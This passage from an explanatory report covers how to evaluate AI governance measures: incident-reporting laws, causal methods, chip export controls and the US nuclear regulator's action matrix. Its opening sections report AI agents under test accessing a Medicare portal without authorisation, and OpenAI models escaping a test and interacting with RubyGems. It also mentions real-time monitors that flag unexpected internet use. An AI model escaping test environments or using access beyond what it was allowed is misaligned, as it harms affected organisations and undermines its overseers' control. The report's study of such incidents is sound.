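The inquiry, by a joint parliamentary committee, questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Kwon apologised and said the company should have told those affected much sooner, even if it had only partial information. He also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" if OpenAI hadn't sent the email. So the Australian government had no working way to detect this breach except through the company responsible for it.

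To detect such events, OpenAI now monitors models in real time during testing, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet in unexpected ways, according to Kwon's testimony reported in Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026). He said this had allowed the company to warn the state of New South Wales of another unauthorised access within 48 hours. If so, the new monitoring worked in its first test, but the only evidence is the company's own account.

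OpenAI is also reviewing tests by its agents from as far back as November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The review covers about 50 petabytes of data and costs more than $500,000 a day. Anthropic told the inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases on Australian sites. That is reassuring, but nobody outside the two companies can tell whether they searched equally well.

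The police told the inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Enforcement here depends on someone complaining, as it does under New York City's system for complaints about hiring software.

The government carried out a separate "rapid review" and on 10 November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", which would cover misbehaviour by AI models as well as cyber incidents, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). This doesn't yet create a duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans legislation, with a new regulator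 and significant penalties. It published the recommendations but not the review's findings, so other governments can't see what investigators think went wrong.

### What AI developers must report

The EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it, including two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

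California, New York and Illinois all include incident reporting in their laws on advanced AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires a report to the state within 72 hours.

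These deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident. OpenAI learned of the Medicare breach on 12 August, so a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 15 August, 57 days after the event, and a 15-day limit by 27 August, 69 days after it. Either would have been a real improvement on 83 days, but neither would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that period, a law would have to require developers to monitor their agents or search their logs at set intervals.

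A report to a regulator also may not reach whoever has to fix the problem. For example, a notice to California's emergency office would not have closed a portal in Canberra. The developer would also have to notify the affected organisation, or the regulator would have to pass the warning on quickly, as NASA does with its alerts. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie report on California's law, lists the sorting of incident reports among the choices the state faces in implementing it.

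The laws also cover fewer events than aviation's system does. Under SB 53, a loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or bodily injury, although the law also covers some cases where a model deceives its developer. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI would probably not have had to report it even if the portal had belonged to California. A threshold like this spares officials thousands of trivial reports but leaves out most near misses.

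European law has a different gap, because it regulates AI models largely as products on the market, while many of the 2026 incidents involved models still in testing. The European Commission maintains that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training run, but *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts disagree about how the AI Office can use its powers over unreleased models. Companies may also fail to report incidents when the law requires it. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report after its models escaped a test in May and interacted with RubyGems, a public software repository.

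### Giving people a reason to report

Developers can avoid the bad publicity, lawsuits and fines that may follow an incident report by never looking for incidents. Penalties for late reporting can strengthen this incentive, because the deadline is counted from when the developer discovers the incident. Australia expects to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics, much as the FAA does for pilots. But the Australian government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent AI misbehaviour. Unless the protection extends to that offence, prosecutors could use a company's report as evidence against it.

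The FAA protects individuals who report, and a pilot can write to NASA without asking her airline, but the AI laws mostly rely on reports from companies. Under a similar system for AI, an engineer who saw an agent break out of a test could report it confidentially to a body with no power to punish her or her employer. That body could warn other developers within days, whereas United Airlines failed to warn TWA in 1974.

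Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. Once NASA deletes the name from a report, any of thousands of pilots might have written it. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so a description of an unusual failure may identify the company and even the team. The body could publish only the general lesson, but other developers would then have less detail to help them check their own systems.

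## Estimating what a measure changed

Even a complete count of incidents gives only the harm that occurred. To judge a measure, an evaluator also needs the counterfactual, which is the harm that would have occurred without the measure. Nobody can observe this. For example, a company can't run its service both with and without a filter for the same users in the same month. Evaluators instead estimate the counterfactual from a comparison, such as users who didn't get the filter, a neighbouring state without the law being evaluated, or the trend before the measure began.

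### Letting chance decide

In a randomised trial, chance determines who gets the measure. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody recorded, so the evaluator can attribute a difference in outcomes to the measure. This design fits safeguards that run on a developer's own servers, such as filters, monitors and warnings to users.

Comparing accounts with and without a filter works less well against determined attackers. Someone blocked by the filter can open new accounts until one lands in the unfiltered half, and their success there makes the filter look more effective than it is. For the most serious misuse, a developer can compare its current filter with a stronger one, so that nobody gets less protection than before.

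A law usually applies to everyone at once, but a regulator can randomise how it enforces the law. The British *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* suggests giving encouragement or information to a random group when everyone has access to a tool. New York City could do the same with its law on hiring software by sending a letter about bias audits to a random half of employers. Suppose 25% of the employers that get the letter commission an audit, compared with 5% of the others, and researchers find 49 wrongful rejections per 1,000 applicants in the first group and 50 in the second. The letter changed the behaviour of only 20% of employers, so the estimated fall among those employers is 1 / 0.2 = 5 per 1,000, provided that the letter had no effect except through the audits.

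Evaluators also need permission to test. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues for making pilots and randomised trials part of AI governance. It describes a law school whose licence for a new AI product would have prohibited any "test or review" of it. The school got the clause removed in last-minute negotiations.

### Comparing places and dates

When a measure can't reach everyone at once, those still waiting for it can serve as the comparison group. A regulator with few inspectors could draw lots to decide which employers or developers to visit first. Staggering a measure this way is easier to defend than a trial that permanently withholds it from some people. Measures are sometimes staggered without a lottery, as when car makers fitted electronic stability control to some models before others.

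The important date is when people changed their behaviour, which may be long after a rule took effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company that told its programmers to double their output with AI. The programmers adopted the tools at different times, so a sudden jump in each person's output would look like a gradual rise in the company's total. The researchers instead measured from the month each programmer started using AI. Evaluators of an AI law could likewise measure from the date each company complied. However, this would estimate the effect of complying rather than the effect of the law, and the first companies to comply may already have been the most careful.

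Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group that gets a measure with the change in a group that doesn't:

$$\text{effect} = (Y_{\text{law, after}} - Y_{\text{law, before}}) - (Y_{\text{no law, after}} - Y_{\text{no law, before}})$$

Suppose that frauds using cloned voices fall from 200 to 150 a year in a state that passes a law against them, and from 180 to 160 in a neighbouring state that doesn't. The law's estimated effect is (150 − 200) − (160 − 180) = −30 frauds a year. Looking only at the first state would give an estimate of −50, and comparing the two states only after the law would give −10.

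The estimate is right only if the two states would have followed parallel trends without the law. Nobody can prove this, but evaluators can check whether the trends were parallel before the law passed. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) used Australia as the comparison for the United States, Britain and Canada because its earlier trends were similar enough. Parallel trends are less likely when a state passes a law in response to a sudden rise in harm, since harm might have fallen again anyway.

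Difference-in-differences works well for state laws on how local employers, landlords or political campaigns use AI. It works much less well for laws on the developers of advanced models, because a developer that improves its safeguards to satisfy California will probably use them in Texas too. Harm would then decrease equally in both states, and the estimated effect would be zero even though the law had worked.

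### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns and lifted the ban late that month, after OpenAI responded to them. The ban was sudden and applied to only one country, so the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky could compare Italian programmers with those in neighbouring countries. They used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code.

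*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, covered over 8,000 users in Italy, Austria and France. Users who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely to release software on a given day during the first two working days of Italy's ChatGPT ban, but this likelihood then recovered. Users who listed no organisation showed no clear change.

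The economists later replaced that version with a larger study. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, followed more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used other measures of output. They found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of output. The 95% confidence interval for overall output runs from a fall of about 4% to a rise of about 9%. Italian users did close fewer issues (reported bugs and other tasks), but less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something on each of the first two working days.

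The early finding of a 50% fall is therefore a poor basis for claims about the harm the ban did. The first version tested four measures of activity in two groups of users for those two days, and only one of the eight results was statistically significant. If the ban had no effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 34% chance of at least one significant result. The later version corrected for this. It also included placebo tests, in which the economists pretended that the ban had happened at other times and found no comparable effects.

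Both versions found that Italians looked for ways around the ban. The economists estimated how much using a synthetic control, which combines data from other places into an artificial comparison, in this case an Italy without a ban. Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Over the week they averaged 21 points above the comparison. The number of people using hard-to-block connections to Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose by almost a tenth. Searching for a VPN doesn't prove that someone used one, and not every new Tor user wanted ChatGPT, but the timing makes evasion the most likely explanation.

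These results concern compliance and cost. The ban was meant to protect personal data, and neither version measured whether it did. Its main benefit for privacy may have come from the changes OpenAI made to get it lifted. If OpenAI made the same changes in other countries, a comparison with Austria or France would not show their effect.

Lifting a ban offers a second test, because an effect the ban caused should reverse when the ban ends. *Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, estimates the effects of the ban and its removal separately, using France or Portugal as the comparison.

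### State laws on AI in election campaigns

A more recent study, *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026), concerns laws that are still in force. Twenty-six American states passed laws between 2019 and 2025 that prohibit deceptive AI-generated content in elections or require campaigns to label it. The study uses detection software to estimate how much AI content 12,977 candidates published between 2023 and 2025.

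The estimated effect of the laws depended on the comparison. When the researchers adjusted for party, office, funding and whether the candidate already held the seat, candidates in states with a prohibition produced about 15% more AI content than those in states with no law. This may be because states where AI content is already common are more likely to pass such a law. The researchers then used a form of difference-in-differences, comparing candidates before and after their own state's law while allowing for changes elsewhere, and found an overall difference close to zero.

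Candidates for federal office published modestly less AI content under a law, while those for state and municipal office showed no clear difference. Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that this is not evidence that the laws changed anyone's behaviour. When a study compares several levels of office, one result may look significant by chance.

The laws may also have worked even though the study found no overall effect. Most cover only "materially deceptive" content, whereas the software counted all AI content, including harmless illustrations, so a law could eliminate every fake video of an opponent and hardly change the total. Most of the laws apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before an election, but the study covered social media posts from five months before the election to one month after. The software also made mistakes, particularly by missing some AI-generated images.

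The researchers also checked 505 posts with images that the software had flagged as AI-generated, and none carried a label. The laws require labels only on deceptive content, so the missing labels don't prove that anyone broke them. Finding out would require judging which images were deceptive, which is harder than detecting AI-generated ones.

### When there is no comparison group

If a national law or a new filter reaches everyone on the same day, the only available comparison may be with earlier data. In an interrupted time series, the evaluator extends the earlier trend and measures how far the later figures depart from it. Suppose confirmed frauds involving a chatbot rise by 10 a month, from 100 to 150, before the developer introduces a filter. If that trend continued, there would be 160 the next month. If there are only 120, the estimated effect is 40 fewer frauds, although the count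 fell by only 30 from the previous month.

This design suits both filters against common misuse and national rules with a clear starting date. It gives wrong estimates when something else changes at the same time, which is common in AI because developers often introduce new safeguards together with a new model. One check is to track a similar harm that the measure shouldn't affect. If harassment falls as sharply as fraud after a developer introduces a fraud filter, the filter probably didn't cause the drop in fraud.

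Some laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. An evaluator can't reliably estimate the effect of such a law by comparing developers just above the threshold with those just below it, because too few developers are near the threshold and they can choose to stay below it.

For safety frameworks, there may be neither a comparison group nor useful data over time. An evaluator can then use contribution analysis, which involves checking for evidence that each step in the results chain happened and considering what else could explain the outcome. Suppose a developer delays a launch and credits its framework. The evaluator would check whether a test result crossed a threshold before the decision, whether the minutes mention that result, and whether the company was short of computing power at the time. This evidence can support a judgement that the framework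 contributed to the delay, but it can't show how many harms the delay prevented. Much of it also comes from the company itself.

### Rare events and short-lived models

Even a good comparison may not show whether a measure works if the harm is rare. Suppose a measure halves the expected number of serious incidents from 10 a year to five. An evaluator using a one-sided 5% test concludes that the measure works only if a count as low as the one observed would occur at most 5% of the time without the measure.

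Counts of rare, independent events follow the Poisson distribution. When 10 incidents are expected, four or fewer occur by chance 2.9% of the time, and five or fewer 6.7% of the time, so the measure passes the test only if there are at most four. If a measure halved the harm, five incidents would be expected, and four or fewer would occur only 44% of the time. The measure would therefore fail the test more often than not.

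| Years of data | Incidents expected without the measure | Highest count that passes | Chance of detecting a true halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 44% |
| 2 | 20 | 12 | 79% |
| 3 | 30 | 20 | 92% |

After three years the evaluator would probably know whether the measure had worked, but by then developers would have replaced the models, and few people would still be using the old ones.

Smaller effects are much harder to detect. A measure that prevents a fifth of the incidents would have only a 10% chance of passing the test after one year. All these figures are optimistic because they assume that the evaluator knows the baseline exactly, that people report the same share of incidents every year, and that incidents are independent. But a single flaw in a popular model can cause many incidents at once, so counts vary more than the Poisson distribution predicts.

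Evaluators can get an answer sooner if they have more incidents to count. If ten similar companies adopt the same measure and pool their data, they would expect 100 incidents a year instead of 10, and the test would almost certainly detect a halving within a year. Evaluators can also count near misses, which can be more numerous, but these are useful only if they fall when serious harm falls.

### Measures that overlap

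Most safeguards operate alongside others, which makes it hard to tell what each one contributes. Suppose 100 dangerous requests reach a model with two filters. The first stops 90, and the second stops nine of the remaining 10, so one gets through. Dropping the second filter to save money would raise the number that get through from one to 10, even though that filter stops only nine requests while the first stops 90.

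The effect of dropping the first filter instead depends on how many of the 90 requests it stopped would also have been stopped by the second. She can't tell this from the log, because those requests never reached the second filter. If the second filter would have stopped 81 of them, dropping either filter would let 9 more requests through. If it would have stopped all 90, the first filter adds nothing while the second is working, though it may still be worth keeping as a backup.

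The same problem affects estimates of what each measure achieved. If two filters would each stop 90 of 100 requests alone and together stop 99, adding their separate results gives 180, which is more than the number of requests. Crediting each filter only with the 9 additional requests that would get through without it gives a total of 18, well below the 99 they stop together. Neither method is wrong, but the figure needed depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to drop one filter needs the 9, and someone deciding whether to have any filters needs the 99.

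A developer can measure how much two filters overlap by running a trial with four groups that get both filters, only the first, only the second, or neither. It can often avoid exposing anyone to danger by running recorded requests through the filters offline. Governments can't test laws this way. When a state passes a reporting duty, whistleblower protections and an audit requirement in the same year, an evaluator can at best estimate their joint effect.

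### Export controls on AI chips

The effects of American export controls on AI chips are the hardest to estimate, because the controls apply to a whole country, overlap with other measures, and keep changing. People also disagree about what the controls are for. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, officials introduced them to keep China from buying chips that could help modernise its armed forces. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes the goal as slowing China's progress in AI. These aims require different evidence, since the controls could slow Chinese AI companies while the armed forces still got the few thousand chips they needed.

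The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issued the first controls in October 2022. They limited, among other things, how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, a chip for China that complied with the limit. The Chinese developer DeepSeek relied on H800s for its V3 and R1 models, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). In October 2023 BIS replaced that limit with one on performance density. It also required licences for exports to many more countries, to stop companies from reselling chips to China. In December 2024 it tightened the rules on chipmaking equipment.

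In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. It also extended export controls to the weights of the most advanced closed models, as *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) explains. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect.

The government then loosened the controls and later tightened them again. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell certain chips, including Nvidia's H200, to China. Officials now consider each application on its merits. Shipments of each product to China may not exceed half of what the maker ships to American customers.

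In November 2026 BIS issued a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent chips in foreign data centres. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives these companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

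### What smuggling estimates can show

Critics cite smuggling as evidence that the controls don't work. The research group Epoch estimated that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, according to CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling*. Epoch put the computing power of these chips at roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself. The upper estimate of the number of chips is more than five times the lower one, which is unsurprising because everyone involved tries to hide the trade.

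Renting chips may matter more than smuggling them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented foreign chips supply 40% of China's AI computing power. In *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, Grunewald (2026) thinks that smuggled and rented chips together probably supply almost half. These estimates are roughly compatible. If rented chips supply 40% of the total and smuggled chips supply a fifth of the rest, or 12% of the total, the two add up to 52%. But the estimates may rely on some of the same data, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

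Supporters of the controls can accept all these figures and blame poor enforcement. Former Commerce Department officials told CBS News that the department failed to act on evidence of smuggling. They spoke anonymously, but official records support one of their claims, that the department added no companies to its main trade blacklist for a year after October 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) identifies a more basic weakness. The controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but don't provide the means to do either.

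If enforcement is the problem, the smuggling is an implementation failure, and more inspectors might fix it. But the earlier rules didn't cover renting, so enforcing them better would not have stopped it, and BIS had to change the design of the rules.

The effect of the controls depends on how much computing power China would have had without them, which even an exact smuggling figure wouldn't show. Suppose China legally bought or made 100 units and smuggled another 25. If it would have had 300 units without the controls, they cut its supply by more than half despite the smuggling. If it would have had only 130, they barely reduced it.

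### China's computing capacity and the lag of its models

Both sides also cite how much computing power China has, which is hard to measure. China stopped submitting machines to the Top500, a public ranking of supercomputers, in 2022. The dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers only 10% to 20% of Chinese computing performance. Fear of further American restrictions may have made Chinese owners more secretive, so the controls may have worsened the data needed to evaluate them.

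Market shares don't show how many chips China has, so they can't show whether the controls helped Chinese chip makers by removing their main competitor, as sceptics argue. Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese makers held 41%. Suppose Nvidia sells 95 chips and Chinese makers sell five. If controls cut Nvidia's sales to seven and Chinese makers still sell five, their share rises from 5% to 42%, but China gets 12 chips instead of 100. Sceptics would need to show that the number of Chinese-made chips grew faster than it would have without the controls.

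People also judge the controls by how many months Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. Suppose the lag is eight months. A supporter can say it would have been four without the controls, and a critic can say it would have been eight anyway. Some critics go further and say it would have been 12, because scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites an article from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, which argues that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress. DeepSeek's use of the limited H800 chips fits all three views, because it doesn't show what the company would have done with better ones.

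*Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a review that found no "substantial evidence" that Cold War export controls had a significant impact on Soviet technology. That is a reason to doubt confident claims of success, but it doesn't show that the controls failed, because evaluators couldn't observe how Soviet technology would have developed without them.

### Why the usual designs don't work here

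There is no comparison group for China. Other countries under similar controls, such as Russia and Iran, have much smaller AI industries, and a weighted average of other countries would not resemble China either. An interrupted time series starting in October 2022 would also pick up the effects of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released less than two months later, and after which demand for AI chips soared around the world. Chinese companies would have changed their plans that winter with or without the controls.

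Contribution analysis gives a partial answer. There is fairly good evidence that the controls made advanced chips more expensive and harder for Chinese companies to get, since the companies would otherwise have had little reason to buy from smugglers. The evidence is weaker on whether China has much less computing power as a result, because nobody knows how many chips its companies would have bought without the controls. There is hardly any evidence on whether a shortage of chips has held back China's best models or its armed forces.

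Evaluators could answer narrower questions about the November 2026 rule, such as whether it changed where chips go. They could compare how chip imports changed after the rule took effect in the five newly covered countries and in similar countries that it doesn't cover.

But smugglers and data centres can move. If 100,000 chips a year go to a neighbouring country instead of Malaysia, Malaysia's imports fall by 100,000 and the neighbour's rise by 100,000. Difference-in-differences with the neighbour as the comparison would then give an effect of −100,000 − 100,000 = −200,000, even though Chinese companies have as many chips as before. Evaluators would need to count chips in every plausible alternative location, including the United States. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who supports the controls, described the new rule to ChinaTalk as real but imperfect progress. One weakness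 discussed there is that the rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States, so Chinese companies could rent computing power in Virginia instead.

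## Rules for scaling, changing or dropping a measure

The argument over export controls is hard to settle partly because people disagree about which results would count as failure. A decision rule helps prevent such disagreement if those responsible write it before they see the data.

### Why the rule comes first

A developer spends $20 million on a filter, and a year later tests show that a $2 million alternative stops more attacks. The $20 million is gone whichever filter the developer uses, so it shouldn't affect the choice. But switching would mean the manager who asked for the money has to admit it was badly spent, so she may look for reasons to keep the old filter for another year.

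Other people have interests too. A product team wants to launch, an agency wants to keep its budget, and the companies a law regulates may want it repealed. The evidence on a measure is usually mixed, so each can sincerely stress the part that suits them.

Goals also shift after the results come in. If an audit law doesn't reduce unfair rejections, its sponsors can say they mainly wanted to raise awareness, which has probably gone up. A measure can't fail if its supporters may choose the goal this late. Writing down the goal at the start doesn't stop them from changing it, but it lets everyone see that they did.

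A rule written in advance can turn out to be wrong, for example because attackers switch to a method that the chosen indicator doesn't cover. The people in charge therefore need a way to depart from the rule, preferably one that requires them to explain why in writing.

### The questions and their order

The decision depends on five questions. Each answer is hard to interpret without the ones before it.

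| Question | What to do if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Did people carry the measure out? | Repair the implementation |
| Did it change the behaviour it was meant to change? | Redesign the measure |
| Did harm fall, compared with what would have happened otherwise? | Redesign it, or drop it if nobody has a better design |
| Is the reduction in harm worth the cost? | Make the measure cheaper or narrower, or drop it |
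| Is it better than the best alternative? | Replace it |

Answering yes to all five questions points to scaling a measure. For New York City's law on hiring software, the answer to the first question is not yet yes, because few employers have published audits and enforcement has been weak. That evidence supports neither repealing the law nor copying it elsewhere. The city should first find out which employers the law covers and enforce it against them. It should also set a deadline for this, because if the law needs more inspectors than the city will ever pay for, its design is at fault.

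A filter can do well on the first two questions and fail on the third. Suppose it makes attackers give up on one company's model, and they all move to an open-weight model that is just as capable. The filter works as designed, but the public is no safer, and the developer can't fix that by improving the filter.

Often the third question can't be answered yet, because a year of data on rare incidents can easily fail to show even a large effect. Dropping every measure without a statistically significant result after a year would end many that work. The decision rule should therefore allow for an inconclusive result and specify who will collect what further evidence, and by when.

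A measure that works can also look unnecessary. If a filter has stopped a type of fraud so well that nobody attempts it any more, the logs will show no blocked attempts. If the harm is mild, the developer can switch the filter off for a small random group and see whether the fraud returns, but for severe harms it would have to rely on red-teaming.

### The nuclear regulator's action matrix

Since 2000, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has used a detailed decision rule, the Reactor Oversight Process, to determine how closely to supervise each reactor. Inspection is the measure it scales up and down.

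Companies that run reactors report performance indicators every quarter, and each value falls into a colour band. One indicator is the number of unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, which is about a year's running for a typical plant. According to the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone*, a value up to 3 is green, above 3 white, above 6 yellow and above 25 red. A reactor would reach red if it shut down unexpectedly about once every 12 days of operation. Some indicators have no yellow or red band because the NRC could not tie them directly to risk.

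NRC inspectors also look for problems, and the agency gives each finding one of the same four colours according to how much it adds to the risk. The agency then uses an "action matrix" to decide its response from the indicators and findings together. The table summarises the version of the matrix in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026).

| Column | What puts a reactor there | Response |
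|---|---|---|
| 1 | All results green | Routine inspections |
| 2 | One or more white results | An extra inspection to review the company's analysis of the causes |
| 3 | One yellow result | A broader inspection, with an independent check of how far the problem extends |
| 4 | Several yellow results or one red | The most intensive inspection, an improvement plan, an outside assessment of the plant's safety culture and a meeting with the commissioners |
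| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company will run the plant safely | An order to shut down |

Since 2023, an indicator that has left the green band has counted against the reactor until inspectors are satisfied with the repair, so a company can't leave a column just by waiting for the number to recover. Leaving Column 4 takes longer because the NRC wants evidence of sustained improvement, and it may monitor the reactor more closely for up to two years afterwards.

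The NRC can also deviate from the matrix, but its executive director has to approve each deviation and inform the commissioners. The NRC lists 23 deviations since 2000, few enough for outsiders to examine each one. One deviation in 2015 put the Monticello plant in Column 2 instead of Column 4.

The Palo Verde plant in Arizona shows why it helps to fix the response in advance. When its results began to worsen, the owner blamed isolated events and statistical anomalies, according to *The NRC's Reactor Oversight Process* (2011) by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the NRC. Under the matrix, the worse results brought more inspectors, who found more such events, which moved the reactors into higher columns. Eventually the owner replaced the plant's senior managers, and performance improved.

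### Why the indicators are nearly always green

Critics have long complained that the indicators rarely leave green. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006) counted 156 results outside green among more than 30,000 reports from 2001 to 2005, and none of the 156 was yellow or red. Forty-six of the 103 reactors never had an indicator outside green.

One reason is that the NRC set the boundary between green and white at a level that 95% of reactors already met, according to UCS's *Reactor Oversight Process*. If nothing had changed, very roughly 5% of results would have been white, but the actual share was about 0.5%. Either the plants improved or their managers learned to get better numbers without improving the plants, and the indicators can't show which.

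The indicators are also slow to reveal a decline. Suppose a reactor's maintenance gets so bad that its average rises from one unplanned shutdown a year to three. If the shutdowns occur at random, there is still a 65% chance of three or fewer in the following year, which is rated green.

Stricter limits would cause more false alarms, though. The NRC was receiving about 6,000 indicator reports a year. If each had a 5% chance of leaving green by bad luck, inspectors would have had to follow up about 300 false alarms a year. Lenient limits make sense for a regulator that checks thousands of numbers, provided that something else catches a gradual decline, which at the NRC is the inspectors' job.

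Inspectors also missed the damage at Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio, where workers discovered a football-sized hole in the lid of the reactor vessel in March 2002. The NRC estimated that no American reactor had come closer to a meltdown since the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. A month after the discovery, the NRC presented its assessment for the previous year, which put Davis-Besse among the best plants in the country.

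An NRC task force, which UCS quotes, later found that the agency had sent few inspectors to Davis-Besse because it regarded the plant as a good performer. Other plants in the region had known problems and took priority. Few inspections led to few findings, so the plant kept its good reputation.

Any rule that reduces monitoring after good results can reduce it too far. A developer that tests a filter less often because it did well last time will find fewer failures simply by testing less, and may then decide to test even less. One remedy is to set a minimum amount of testing that doesn't depend on earlier results.

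UCS also alleges that NRC managers changed the colours of findings according to how many inspectors were free. The evidence is weak. It is mostly claims by unnamed insiders and the observation that each of the NRC's four regions had an average of five or six reactors outside Column 1, which could have other explanations. But the NRC does have an incentive to do this, because it assigns the colours and also has to provide the inspectors that a bad colour requires.

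### Tightening and loosening the matrix

The GAO concluded in 2006 that the NRC was slow to pick up early signs of decline. The NRC generally agreed, and had begun to pay more attention to safety culture, which includes whether staff feel free to raise problems and whether managers fix them. Some people in the industry objected that safety culture was too subjective to measure.

The NRC later checked whether the new information had predictive value by looking at plants with many findings that shared an underlying weakness, such as a failure to follow up known problems. *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* (Gavrilas, 2025) reports that these plants were at least twice as likely as others to drop out of Column 1 within a year. Few AI indicators have been shown to predict later outcomes in this way.

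The NRC has more recently loosened the rule. Until 2026, three white results in the same area of performance put a reactor in Column 3. Mirela Gavrilas, then the NRC's executive director, recommended ending this, and the commissioners agreed in January 2026 (Safford 2026, *Staff Requirements*). White results alone can no longer move a reactor beyond Column 2. Gavrilas argued that white results signify only low to moderate risk, and that no plant had reached Column 3 by accumulating them since 2015. She also listed drawbacks, including that a plant with persistent problems might stay in Column 2 for too long.

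The fact that no plant had done so since 2015 is weaker evidence than it seems. In 2006, two white results in the same area could be enough, but the NRC changed the definition in December 2015, which may partly explain why fewer plants met it. Companies also knew that another white result would bring a more expensive inspection. The lack of cases could therefore mean either that this penalty is unnecessary or that it is working.

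Another change gives companies a reason to look for their own faults. If a company finds a white problem itself, the problem no longer counts towards the reactor's column, although inspectors still check the repair. The FAA similarly protects pilots who report their own mistakes. However, Gavrilas acknowledges that a series of self-reported problems could hide a general decline.

In March 2026 the commissioners went further with a decision that, together with other changes, cuts routine inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026). The agency's main reasons were that the plants had become safer and that some inspections took a lot of time and found very little. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said in Nuclear News' *NRC adopts ROP updates* (2026) that the changes "right-size our oversight program".

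The NRC had better grounds for this decision than most governments have for their decisions about AI. Its staff had reviewed how many findings each type of inspection produced, what might go wrong without it, and what inspectors thought of it. But the effect of the cut will be hard to judge, because the agency is also changing how it screens findings and expects to document fewer minor ones. The number of findings will probably fall whether or not the plants are safer. Evaluators will need data that depend less on inspection hours, such as unplanned shutdowns and events that nearly damaged a reactor core. Ideally, the NRC would say in advance how large a rise in such events would make it restore the hours.

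The industry wants to drop one of the indicators too. In *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, a proposal from the industry's trade association, Riti (2026) argues that the NRC no longer needs a separate count of unplanned shutdowns "with complications", those in which operators had to take additional actions. The main indicator already includes these shutdowns, inspectors follow up every unplanned shutdown, and companies keep asking what counts as a complication.

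But the complications indicator turns white above one complicated shutdown in a year, while the indicator for all shutdowns turns white only above three. A reactor with two complicated shutdowns and no others would therefore be white on complications and green on total shutdowns. The NRC could check, for every time the complications indicator turned white, whether something else would have triggered the same response. If something else would have every time, the indicator is redundant. The same check works for a filter or a reporting duty that someone proposes to drop.

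An AI developer could copy the structure of the matrix, with a white result leading to a retest within a month, a yellow one to restrictions on new accounts, and a red one to withdrawal of the affected function. Choosing the limits would be harder for the developer than it was for the NRC, which had years of records and about a hundred similar reactors to draw on. The first limits for AI safeguards will mostly be guesses, and developers would have to revise them as models become more capable.

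### Looking at the data more than once

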